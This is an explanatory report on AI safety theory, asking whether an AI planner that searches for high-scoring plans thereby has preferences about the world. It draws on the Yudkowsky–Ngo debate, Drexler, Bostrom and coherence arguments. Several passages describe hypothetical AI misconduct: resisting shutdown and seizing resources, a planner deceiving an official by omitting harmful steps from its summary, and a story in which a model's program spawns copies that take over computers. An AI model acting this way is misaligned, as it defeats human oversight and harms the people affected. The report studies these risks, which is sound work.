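# Does searching for plans that achieve outcomes imply preferences about the world?

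## Background: how a planner works and how the dispute arose

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that takes a goal and returns a course of action for reaching it from the present situation, whether or not the system also carries out the plan. Examples include a route finder, a chess program, and a language model asked to schedule a building project. Researchers who worry about very capable AI disagree about how a very capable planner would work internally. Some hold that the reasoning that finds powerful plans is dangerous in itself, and that it matters little whether a machine or a person acts on the result. Others hold that a machine could plan better than any human within a limited task and still have no preferences about how the world turns out. The disagreement matters because a common proposal for using powerful AI safely is to have it suggest plans and leave people to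 act on them.

### The four steps of plan search

Plan search, the method at issue, runs as follows. The planner generates candidate plans. For each one, a world model (the planner's internal means of predicting what would follow from a plan) produces a predicted outcome. An objective, which is the rule that assigns scores during the search, turns each predicted outcome into a number. The planner keeps the candidate with the highest number and returns it. If C is the set of candidates, M(p) the outcome that the world model predicts for plan p, and U the objective, then the search returns

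p* = argmax U(M(p)), over all p in C.

When the world model can give only probabilities, the planner multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability under the plan, then adds the results to get the plan's average score.

Practical planners do not check every candidate. One truck can visit 100 villages in about 10^158 different orders, so planners build plans piece by piece, drop unpromising ones early, and return a plan that is good but not provably the best. The result therefore depends on both the objective and which plans the search generates easily, because a plan that never enters C cannot be chosen, however well it would have scored.

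People on both sides of the dispute describe this machinery in much the same way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes the core of engineering design as a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more abstractly describes a search over inputs, where one function predicts the result of each input and a second scores that result. The dispute is therefore about how to interpret the procedure and what else comes with it once it becomes very powerful.

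### Vaccine for 100 villages

Suppose a health ministry asks a planner to get vaccine to 100 villages in 30 days, and the search finds three serious candidates. The ministry's usual trucks would reach 80 villages, and hired trucks would reach 90. A third plan would reach 97 by taking fuel reserved for the generators at rural clinics. If the objective counts only the villages reached, the search returns the third plan.

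A good world model would predict that the clinics lose power, perhaps down to the hour. The planner would still choose the third plan, because the objective gives that part of the prediction no weight and the plan scores 97 against 90 for the hired trucks. If the objective had subtracted one point for every clinic without power, and the third plan had cut off eight of them, its score would have dropped to 89 and the planner would have chosen the hired trucks, with no change to the candidates, the world model or the selection step.

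A preference over world states is, roughly, a disposition to bring about some states of the actual world rather than others. One could say that the planner prefers a world with 97 vaccinated villages to one with 90, since changing the predicted numbers enough changes which plan it outputs. One could also say that it has no preference about villages and merely ranks three descriptions by a number attached to each, which a spreadsheet can do. Hardly anyone would say that it prefers dark clinics. The four steps are compatible with either of the first two readings, and examining the winning plan more closely will not show which is right.

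### Episodes, consequences and convergent subgoals

A task episode is one run of a task, with a start and an end, and only what happens between them counts toward the score. If the vaccine episode ends on day 30, the score doesn't change when a village gets its doses on day 31 or a generator fails the following month. For a planner that only writes plans, the episode may be much shorter and end when the ministry receives the document.

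In this debate, consequentialist reasoning means choosing an output because of its predicted effects. The term does not refer to consequentialism, the ethical theory. The vaccine planner reasons this way in at least a minimal sense, because it picks the third plan for its predicted effect on the count of villages.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve many different long-term goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, using the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so if it picks its actions by how much chess they lead to, it will resist being switched off. Omohundro argued that, for similar reasons, it will try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources that belong to someone else, unless its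 designers are very careful.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its general form: certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for these aims because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without having a drive to do so, because they want to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

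Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". A system with a lasting goal of vaccinating villages would have a reason to keep the trucks after day 30 and to prevent anyone from shutting it down. But the argument does not show that a system which searches for plans has such a goal. A goal with a modest subject can still make large demands. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the aim of playing the best possible game of chess.

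### From tool AI to the 2021 conversations

The argument about planners took much of its present shape in 2012. In May of that year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He explained why GiveWell would not recommend giving to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

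Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking the first. Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes of A and the other actions that score well. He thought it was a category error to describe a tool as wanting something. He expected calculating and acting to stay separable in advanced AI, since programmers could separate them in nearly all the software he knew of. He responded to the worry that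 a tool would have to gather information by saying that D is fixed, and that if more data would help, the tool can report this and leave people to decide.

In the vaccine case, the proposal does not change the first step, the search, so a tool finds the third plan as easily as an agent does. The protection comes from the second step, where an official reads about the clinic fuel before anyone drives to the depot.

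Yudkowsky, who had answered by September 2012, called the proposal a planning oracle and directed much of his criticism at that second step. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no one can read, so the system must select what to tell the user. A precise definition of a good explanation tends to refer to the explanation's effect on the user's beliefs. The planner then has to run a second search, in which it predicts how the user will respond to each possible explanation and chooses among them by score. Yudkowsky allowed that planning oracles might turn out to be the right idea, but he denied that they would spare anyone the hard safety work, because most of the machinery inside an oracle would also be inside an agent.

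This reply works well against the idea that a planner can produce a summary without modelling the user. It is weaker as an argument that the planner wants anything, because modelling the user does not by itself show that the planner cares what the user does.

Bostrom took up the same proposals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, and might be a tool that isn't agent-like. A companion post, *Superintelligence 16*, interprets Bostrom as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so tools would resemble agents in the ways that cause trouble. The post then asks whether search processes and goals are basically the same thing, a question close to the one this report addresses.

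Drexler's 2019 report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, approached the question from software engineering. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task and stops, rather than as a single mind that maximizes some quantity. He pointed out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and that making it more intelligent would not broaden that goal. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he took the importance of concerns about agents for granted, and that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge relatively easily in the world he described.

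In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated the question on the chat service Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. Ngo asked about a system that makes superhuman plans and only writes them down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. Ngo then described a planner that works on hypothetical situations, and suggested that it differs from an agent trying to achieve goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent design and possibly a less dangerous one, but said it would become very dangerous if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical, even with no other change inside. He also asked readers not to summarize any of this as his main argument, because what he says in such conversations depends on where the other person is stuck.

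### What the two sides claim

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that finding plans that succeed in a complicated world is itself consequentialist reasoning. They believe that a search strong enough to solve very hard problems is dangerous whether it outputs an action, a plan or an answer, and that having humans act on the output makes it only slightly safer.

Drexler holds that a system can optimize strongly within a bounded task without having preferences about the world beyond it. A bounded task has limits on time, resources and which effects count towards its score. Effects outside those limits do not add to the score, so the search does not aim at them.

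Both are claims about the planner's cognition, and neither implies that its plans will be harmless. The third vaccine plan leaves clinics dark regardless of what happens inside the system that found it. Drexler accepts that even an adviser with no incentive to manipulate its clients may offer an option that meets the request in a perverse way, and that avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He also expects bad interactions among AI services to be routine. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger came from the structure of planning, not from an inner property of caring about reality. He could therefore give up the word "preference" and keep most of his conclusion, which is one reason the two sides so often argue about different things.

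The difference shows when someone objects to the plan, such as an official who strikes out the clinic fuel. A planner with no preference about the actual villages searches again under the new limit and returns the plan with hired trucks, while one disposed to bring about the 97 has a reason to get its original plan past the official, for instance by listing the fuel as surplus.

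## What counts as a preference over world states

Whether the vaccine planner prefers a world with 97 vaccinated villages depends on what "preference" means, and people in this dispute use the word in at least four senses. The loosest, a fitted utility, requires only that the system's choices fit some utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number. The second, a search criterion, is the rule a system uses to rank options while it searches. The third is what Soares calls wanting in the behaviourist sense, which means reliably causing an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The fourth and most demanding, a standing end, is an outcome that the system represents internally and keeps pursuing when its task and instructions change.

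### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The idea of a fitted utility comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five conditions on the agent's preferences. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that when B ranks between A and C, the agent considers some gamble on A and C as good as B. Independence means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Reduction means that the agent values a gamble whose prize is another gamble the same as a single gamble with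 the combined odds.

An agent meets all five conditions if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always chooses a lottery with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, we can set the utility of 80 vaccinated villages at 0 and that of 100 at 1. If an official considers vaccinating 90 villages for certain exactly as good as a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 80, then 90 villages have a utility of 0.6. Similar comparisons determine the utilities of other outcomes. The official doesn't have to think in utilities, because the numbers only summarize a pattern of choices.

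The usual argument that a capable AI would meet the conditions is that an agent that violates them ends up worse off by its own standards. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. *There are no coherence theorems* objects to treating this money-pump argument as mathematics because, unlike the theorem, it depends on substantive assumptions about the world that may be false.

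Drexler points out that the conditions exclude very little, even if every capable system meets them. An agent visibly breaks them only if no utility function fits its choices. An agent that never acts can't break them, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally, since any choice is then as good as any other. An agent that acts only once can't break them either, because it takes at least two choices to be inconsistent. So a brick meets the conditions, as does a planner that returns one plan, however clever, and shuts down. Drexler adds that a translator that works as a fixed function from one string of text to another can improve with more knowledge and reasoning without ever breaking the conditions.

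### Shah's argument and two replies

Systems that act many times can be described as utility maximizers almost as easily as systems that act once. The economist Eduardo Zambrano (2005) proved that an observer who sees only a decision maker's sequence of actions, and knows nothing about its payoffs or beliefs, can always explain that sequence as the choices of some utility maximizer.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), applied a similar construction to an argument about AI risk. On that argument, a superintelligent system would make no mistakes that humans could exploit, so people should model it as maximizing expected utility, and expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah takes any policy, meaning a complete rule for what a system does after each possible history h, and defines

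u(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets a utility of 1 at every step and any other policy gets less, so the system maximizes u perfectly. The same is true of every system, even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, so the existence of a utility function that fits a system's behaviour can't distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one. The construction assumes a world without chance, where transitivity is the only one of the theorem's conditions that still applies. Shah was arguing only against inferring goals from intelligence alone, and left the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems for separate discussion.

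Katja Grace (2021) gives the best reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace agrees that an observer can always attribute to the robot a preference for exactly those twitches, but argues that whether the robot is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has internally. Consider an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening use only. The user now pays $6 for less than the first membership offered. Some utility function fits these purchases. But if the program prefers more money and better memberships, it has wasted money, and the program or its makers have a reason to correct this behavior.

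Grace expects such corrections to make a system's existing aims more consistent. The system would then waste less effort and pursue those aims more effectively, so coherence would make goal-directed behaviour more likely, though not certain. It is unclear how much more likely. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and Grace allows that the argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences inside it.

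*A simple toy coherence theorem* instead assumes a world without chance and lets the utility function value only the state at a final time. Suppose a truck can drive to any village at any time, but its driver always leaves it where it is. If this policy is optimal, village A must be worth at least as much as village B, because a truck that starts in A stays there when it could have reached B. By the same reasoning, B must be worth at least as much as A. This holds for every pair of villages, so the policy is optimal only if all final positions are equally good. The result no longer holds if earlier steps can also earn rewards. For example, staying put could be optimal because the driver gets a point for every hour of rest.

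Both replies seem right, but neither shows that intelligence implies a preference over world states. Grace's reply assumes a system that already has preferences, and the toy theorem assumes that those preferences concern a later state. Training could make the second assumption true, since a process that grades later results will penalize a truck that never moves. The conclusion then depends on the training, which differs between systems.

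### What a preference can be about

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences. An agent acting on preferences over future states chooses according to how the world will be when the course of action is over, or long afterwards. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. Yudkowsky had illustrated inconsistent preferences with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and keeps returning to the same pizzas. Byrnes observes that the customer is wasting money if they only want a particular pizza, but is spending a little on entertainment if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

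The other preferences differ in what they are about. In the vaccine case, a preference over final states might count the villages vaccinated by the end of day 30. A preference over whole histories could also count a clinic's loss of power on day 12, even if power was back by day 20. A preference about the planner's own actions might be never to write an order for clinic fuel. This differs from caring about the clinics, because the planner would refuse to write such an order even to stop thieves from emptying the tanks of eight other clinics. The planner might also prefer plans with a certain property, such as fitting on two pages or leaving the ministry in charge.

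In plan search, a preference over states or histories scores the predicted outcome of a plan p, written U(M(p)). A preference about the plan scores p itself, or p together with its outcome. Shah's construction can fit any behaviour because it rewards the system's own actions.

Byrnes uses the distinction to sketch a corrigible AI, one that lets people switch it off or change its goals and does not try to influence their choice. The AI scores every plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips (an arbitrary example goal) and, separately, on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then picks a plan that does well on both. No ranking of final states captures the second idea, because an AI could take control from people now and return it much later, and people would still end up in control. A plan to stop being corrigible would score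 badly, so the AI would have a reason to reject it.

Byrnes leaves open how an AI would learn such a concept and what it would do where the concept breaks down. The sketch still includes preferences over future states, which Byrnes expects powerful AI to have. Byrnes also concedes that an AI that cares only about the future will be more effective at shaping it. A commenter on the post pointed out that preferences over histories can motivate interference too. An AI that scores histories partly by whether a person presses the off-switch has an incentive to influence whether the person presses it.

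### Scope and time horizon

Preferences also differ in scope (how much of the world counts) and time horizon (how far into the future counts). An objective that scores the power supply of every clinic in the country at noon tomorrow has a wide scope and a short horizon, while one that scores a single village's vaccination rate every year for a century has a narrow scope and a long horizon.

A preference's horizon is separate from how long the preference lasts. A person who wakes up every morning wanting a good lunch has a preference that lasts for decades but concerns only the next few hours. A planner might score plans by their effects over a century but hold that objective only for the two seconds the search takes.

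### Criteria, wanting and standing ends

A system has a search criterion if it produces its output by scoring candidates and keeping the best one. The criterion concerns world states if the score depends on predicted states of the world. Researchers can test for such a criterion by changing the score or the prediction inside the system and seeing whether the output changes. The vaccine planner was built with such a criterion, but when it compares 97 villages with 90, it is counting villages in its world model, and the criterion may not persist after the run ends.

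Soares says a system wants an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it causes that outcome across a wide range of starting situations and despite a wide range of obstacles, whatever its internal states. Soares illustrates this with a blender, paraphrasing Yudkowsky. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals without knowing how it worked.

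Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, so a claim that a system wants something is incomplete unless it specifies the starting situations and the obstacles. Soares also claims that wanting and skill at long tasks go together, but this is not part of the definition.

To have a standing end, a system must represent an outcome internally, and that representation must affect its choices across different tasks and persist when its instructions change. Suppose the ministry next asks the planner to schedule school repairs. The planner has a standing end if the internal representation that guided the vaccine plan also leads it to send the builders' trucks through unvaccinated villages, even though this makes the repair plan worse for the schools.

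*Is strong coherence anti natural* describes a stricter condition: a system's decisions must approximately maximize one fixed utility function over states, and its ultimate goals must never change. The post argues that humans and animals do not meet this condition because their values influence decisions differently in different contexts. A standing end requires much less, since a person can have several, give one up after ten years and neglect another on a bad day.

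### Four systems compared

| System | Fitted utility | Search criterion | Behaviourist wanting | Standing end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, against a few obstacles | No |
| Translation system | Yes | Often, but over sentences | Hardly | No |
| Vaccine planner | Yes | Yes, over predicted outcomes | Not from a single run | Not from the search alone |

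A calculator works out 7 × 8 by fixed steps, without comparing possible answers, and does nothing about a flat battery. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings the room to 20 whether the room starts at 12 or 17, and does so again after someone opens a window. But it doesn't make plans and can't deal with an unplugged heater. Its setting represents a temperature and may last all winter, but it isn't a standing end, because one turn of the dial replaces it completely.

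Many translation programs generate several candidate sentences and keep the one that scores best as a translation of the original. This search criterion ranks text, not the text's effects on the world. If a reader misunderstands the translation, the program does nothing to correct the misunderstanding.

The vaccine planner predicts effects on the world, but if the trucks break down on day 4, it does nothing until someone asks for a new plan. If the ministry asks again after every setback, the two together may reach 97 villages from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In that case, the combination wants the outcome in the behaviourist sense. But the pursuit stops if the ministry loses interest in vaccines, which suggests the persistence came from the ministry.

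The thermostat has a minimal preference in this sense but does not search, while the planner searches but has no such preference, so neither property implies the other by definition. Inferring a preference from search takes a further argument about what very powerful search requires.

### Which senses support instrumental convergence

We can't infer that a system will try to survive or seek resources just because a utility function fits what it does, since one can be fitted even to the behaviour of a brick. If a system searches for plans by scoring the world states they lead to, we can infer something about the plans it will favour. For example, if more fuel means reaching more villages by day 30, the search will favour plans that obtain more fuel, as the third vaccine plan does. This doesn't imply that the planner will protect itself, unless its own survival raises the scores of the plans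 it is comparing.

If wanting an outcome just means achieving it despite obstacles, as on the behaviourist view, then it supports predictions only about the kinds of obstacles a system has been seen to overcome. A thermostat keeps a room warm despite draughts but does nothing to stop an electrician from disconnecting it. Suppose a system reached 97 villages despite broken trucks and bad roads. To predict that it would also resist being switched off, we would need evidence that it persists against officials as well as bad roads. If it had reached the villages even when officials tried to switch it off, we would have observed that resistance rather than inferred it.

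A lasting goal gives the strongest support for saying that a system has preferences over world states, if the goal concerns the state of the world and extends beyond the current task. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent with this kind of goal. A lasting goal about the system's own conduct is different. For example, a planner whose only lasting goal is never to write an order for clinic fuel can achieve it by writing nothing.

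## The argument that the search itself is dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument about powerful planners that does not depend on the planner having a lasting goal. It starts from what hard problems are like. Neither of them wrote it out as a list in the 2021 conversations, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Hard problems in the real world are searches for an input whose result scores highly.
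2. Whatever solves such a problem has to predict consequences and find ways around obstacles.
3. The machinery that does this for one target would do it for other targets with few changes.
4. Every output of an AI has effects on the world.
5. So calling the output a plan or an answer, rather than an action, removes little or none of the danger.

Yudkowsky presents this as what happens by default in the first systems that current methods are likely to produce, not as a law about all possible minds. When Ngo said in a discussion with him that an AI able to solve such problems would need a very general search, Yudkowsky objected that almost nothing is necessary across every possible design.

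### Why hard problems call for search

Ngo suggested that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing goals. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. He argued that because the world is complicated, even a simple result can require a very complicated input. For example, getting vaccine to 97 villages is a simple goal, but a rulebook that achieved it in any district would need an entry for every washed-out bridge, fuel shortage and broken refrigerator. A planner that predicts where each route leads can do without those entries. Ngo accepted this part of the argument.

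Here, "search" includes more than the four steps of plan search. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, does impressive work by recognizing patterns rather than by searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but remarked that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. Yet a cat also does much of its hunting by looking up stored responses rather than by plan search. These responses all help it catch the mouse because earlier failures adjusted the ones that didn't. In Yudkowsky's view, the search happens partly in the cat's brain and partly in the history that shaped it.

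This breadth makes the first step easy to accept, since evolution, training and deliberate planning can all find inputs with high-scoring results. It also means the step implies less about any particular planner. If the search happened during training, the finished system may never compare two plans, in which case it doesn't even have a search criterion.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky explains why the same machinery would work for other targets with the example of a system that learns to drive red cars. It wasn't trained on blue cars, but driving them is almost the same problem, so the patterns that training finds for red cars are very close to those needed for blue ones. Developers could perhaps get the system to refuse to drive blue cars. A system that drives red cars well but lacks even the ability to drive blue ones is possible in principle, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect gradient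 descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to find it first.

In this analogy, red cars stand for the task people want done, such as designing machines molecule by molecule, and blue cars stand for what they fear, such as manipulating people. A hard task breaks down into many subproblems, and Yudkowsky expects training to find general patterns that solve them all before it finds a separate trick for each. Much of his evidence is about humans, who can design cars even though no part of their brain evolved for it. They also developed nuclear power using abilities that natural selection had favoured for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another.

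AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is evidence against this argument. Yudkowsky had expected superintelligent systems to solve protein folding, but admitted that he could not have predicted that a program with so little general ability would do it by 2021. Ngo asked what makes designing molecular machines different. Yudkowsky did not believe that the design work required the same kind of thinking as protein folding, but he thought the question might matter a lot, because if it did, a successor to AlphaFold might do the work just as safely.

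Even if the comparison with cars is right, it is about ability. Yudkowsky says that the system need never have driven a blue car. The comparison suggests that a strong planner is retargetable, meaning it could pursue a different goal equally well if given a different instruction. Something else, such as a careless user or an accident inside the network, has to supply the new goal. A vaccine planner that could also plan a coup is dangerous to leave unsecured, but having that ability doesn't mean it is planning one.

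### What a human reader adds

Ngo thought AI might be safer when it solves intellectual problems than when it achieves outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world," and that calling the task intellectual in a code comment doesn't change the output's effects. If a superintelligence designed molecular machines and their DNA sequences had to reach a laboratory, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read the sequences and retype them into an email instead of letting the AI send them.

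Even a pocket calculator's outputs have effects, so having effects can't show that an output is dangerous. Yudkowsky further argues that the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. He can easily write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", and it is safe because no difficult thinking went into the message. A plan that people could follow but could never have come up with is different. To find it, the planner had to understand many complicated things about the world and steer through them, and it may have steered somewhere its users did not intend.

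Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much it helps to have people read an AI's plans and carry them out. In a November 2021 draft summary of the debate, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thought this might be a small improvement. Yudkowsky replied that it is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world in human hands, and that if they are too weak to have any inhumanly large effect, the AI is about as useful as a rock. Shah was more hopeful. He thought a written plan could cause extinction only if it was so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't notice where it led, and that AI might become able to do what is needed before it could write such plans.

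They may both be right, about different plans. An official who reads that the trucks will take clinic fuel can remove that part of the plan. Nobody could check the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind, in which megabytes of instructions tell tiny manipulators where to put trillions of atoms. The important question is whether some plans are strong enough to be worth having, too hard for people to find, and still easy enough for them to check. Mathematical proofs are often much easier to check than to find. The five steps don't rule out plans like that for messier problems, but they don't show that such plans exist either.

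### Outcome pumps

Yudkowsky asks people to picture an AI that maximizes paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine, a kind of device he calls an outcome pump. The machine has no beliefs or desires. It emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, it will emit instructions for building them. Yudkowsky's point is that the danger comes from facts about what produces paperclips, not from the psychology of whatever emits the instructions.

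Yudkowsky got the idea while writing a story about time travel in which history has to stay consistent. The people who built the time machine die in the story, because if they had lived they would have stopped the traveller from going back. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence would be weaker than a time machine, since a time machine could pick winning numbers in a fair lottery. He uses the machine to stop people from imagining a stupid superintelligence, and argues that a superintelligence won't miss a way to get more paperclips if we can think of it ourselves.

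After the dialogue appeared, a reader proposed distinguishing outcome pumps, which are effective at bringing about some outcome, from consequentialists, which consider possibilities internally and choose among them. Yudkowsky replied that people should at first forget about consequentialists and talk only about powerful outcome pumps, because they need to understand the work before the engines that do it. His reply shifts the argument from search criteria to something close to wanting in the behaviourist sense.

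The shift makes the argument more secure but harder to apply to planners. Anything that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips is dangerous by definition. A planner fits that description only if it chooses its outputs based on everything they would cause, including their effect on whoever reads them. The vaccine planner chooses a plan based on what would happen if the ministry carried it out, so it would return the same plan even if its world model predicted that the ministry would throw it away.

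### Dangerous plans

People in this debate often confuse the conclusion that most high-scoring plans for a hard task would be dangerous to carry out with the conclusion that the planner itself pursues a goal.

Without assuming anything about the planner, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the search for plans is itself dangerous. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raymond Arnold, recounts the argument in partly fictionalized form. Wentworth considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most would fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with nearly everything. And most ways of acquiring power are hostile to human values, which are so complicated that few plans happen to respect them. Even an honest and transparent oracle would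 have to find a good plan on this list. Wentworth concludes that the difficulty lies in the search, and that people are mistaken to look for it in the AI that decides and acts.

Arnold raised the possibility that people could read the plans and reject the bad ones. Wentworth answered that the space of plans is so vast that good ones are extremely rare, whereas many people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding half of them reasonable. Readers of the post then argued about how much this matters. If one plan in 100 million is good and judging each plan takes ten hours, finding a good one takes about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

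But if judges can tell which of two bad plans is closer to a good one, the search can move in that direction and repeat, rather than wait for a good plan to turn up by chance. If each yes-or-no answer halves the number of remaining plans, picking out one plan in 100 takes about 7 answers, and one in ten billion takes about 33. This assumes that people can recognize when a plan is getting better, which Yudkowsky doubts for the plans he has in mind.

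The counting argument also has a gap, because a planner returns the highest-scoring plan among those its search generates, not a random draw from all the plans that would work. If it builds plans out of routes that the ministry's trucks have driven before, few of its candidates will involve seizing power, however many such plans exist. Wentworth's argument is strongest for a search that considers nearly every possible plan and selects only for success. The obvious reply is that familiar plans don't cure cancer, so a search limited to them is safe partly because it achieves less.

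Soares gives another reason to worry about the plan, under the heading "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". Suppose a plan for founding a company makes whoever follows it rich nearly every time. To succeed so reliably, it must contain ways of dealing with whatever comes up, perhaps including methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Such a plan is alarming no matter who or what wrote it. Soares compares it to a laser, because its parts reinforce one another instead of working against one another. People want the plan to overcome obstacles, as if the beam could stay on target through fog and mirrors. But shutting the AI down or changing its aim is also an obstacle to the plan, and people don't want the plan to overcome that.

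The laser comparison fits a plan in progress better than a written plan. An unused document can't correct for anything, so an official who rejects it meets no resistance. Soares anticipates this objection by using "plan" to also cover any loop in which an AI and people keep revising their course together. Whether such a loop resists interruption depends on which part keeps it on course. If the ministry does this, the loop stops when the ministry stops.

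### Dangerous planners

Ngo made a similar distinction for the planner. An AI does consequentialist reasoning when it works out the best plan for a scenario someone describes, but it is a consequentialist if it chooses what to say to achieve its own goals. In the notation of plan search, the first AI maximizes U(M(p)), where M(p) is the predicted outcome if someone carries out plan p. The second maximizes U(M(say p)), where "say p" means showing the plan to its reader.

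Suppose the directors of the rural clinics would refuse to give up their fuel. A planner that scores M(p) predicts the refusal and may write a plan in which the trucks collect the fuel at night. The plan treats the directors badly, but the official can read it and object. A planner that scores M(say p) also predicts the official's objection, so it may deceive the official by leaving the night visits out of the summary. Deceiving the official would not improve the first planner's score.

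Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, just as the visual cortex is about which objects it recognizes. Yudkowsky called this a request for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path to an outcome no matter what produced it. That is true of plans, but it doesn't answer Ngo's question about the planner.

Later, Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that the AI wouldn't sort its thoughts into those two kinds, and that an AI that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. His reply is strong if the planner scores the effects of its own outputs. If it scores only what happens once someone carries out the plan, deceiving the official who approves the plan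 doesn't raise the score. But Yudkowsky doubts that gradient descent would reliably produce a planner that cares only about hypothetical situations.

Shah's summary states the further premises the argument needs to show that the planner is dangerous: developers select systems for doing impressive things, this selection does not determine which goals the systems' plans serve, and most goals favour survival and power. Shah agrees that consequentialist reasoning is frightening, but only when it is aimed at a bad goal, and he thinks there is a fair chance that it will be aimed at a good enough one without much extra effort. Yudkowsky sees little value in distinguishing the plan from the planner. When Shah's draft described a dangerous plan that no "agent" specifically wanted, Yudkowsky called the notion confused and said he would rather discuss the matter without the word "agent".

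The first four steps of the argument support the two conclusions to different degrees:

| Step | The plan is dangerous | The planner pursues something |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems are searches for high-scoring results | Helps, because the score can leave out serious harms | Shows at most a search criterion |
| Solving them takes prediction and ways around obstacles | Helps, because some obstacles are people | Shows skill, but not an aim |
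| The same machinery serves other targets | Not needed | Shows that a harmful aim would be easy to add |
| Every output has effects | Needed, since a plan does harm only if it leads to action | Shows how a planner with an aim could act on it |

The argument that the plans are dangerous also depends on Wentworth's claim that hostile plans outnumber friendly ones, including among the plans a real search would generate. Arguing that the planner itself is dangerous requires a reason to think that training gives it a goal that covers the effects of its own outputs.

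### A model that wants nothing

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, takes the separation further with a story about a language model that lacks the traits people usually fear. It has no wants or memory, and it can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs all the code.

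The program is a crude agent, although the model had no preference for creating one. Training had made the model good at answering questions, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the user's question. Veedrac imagines that if the user ran the program, copies of it could start to coordinate, improve one another and take over the local computers, even though the original model would be no smarter than before.

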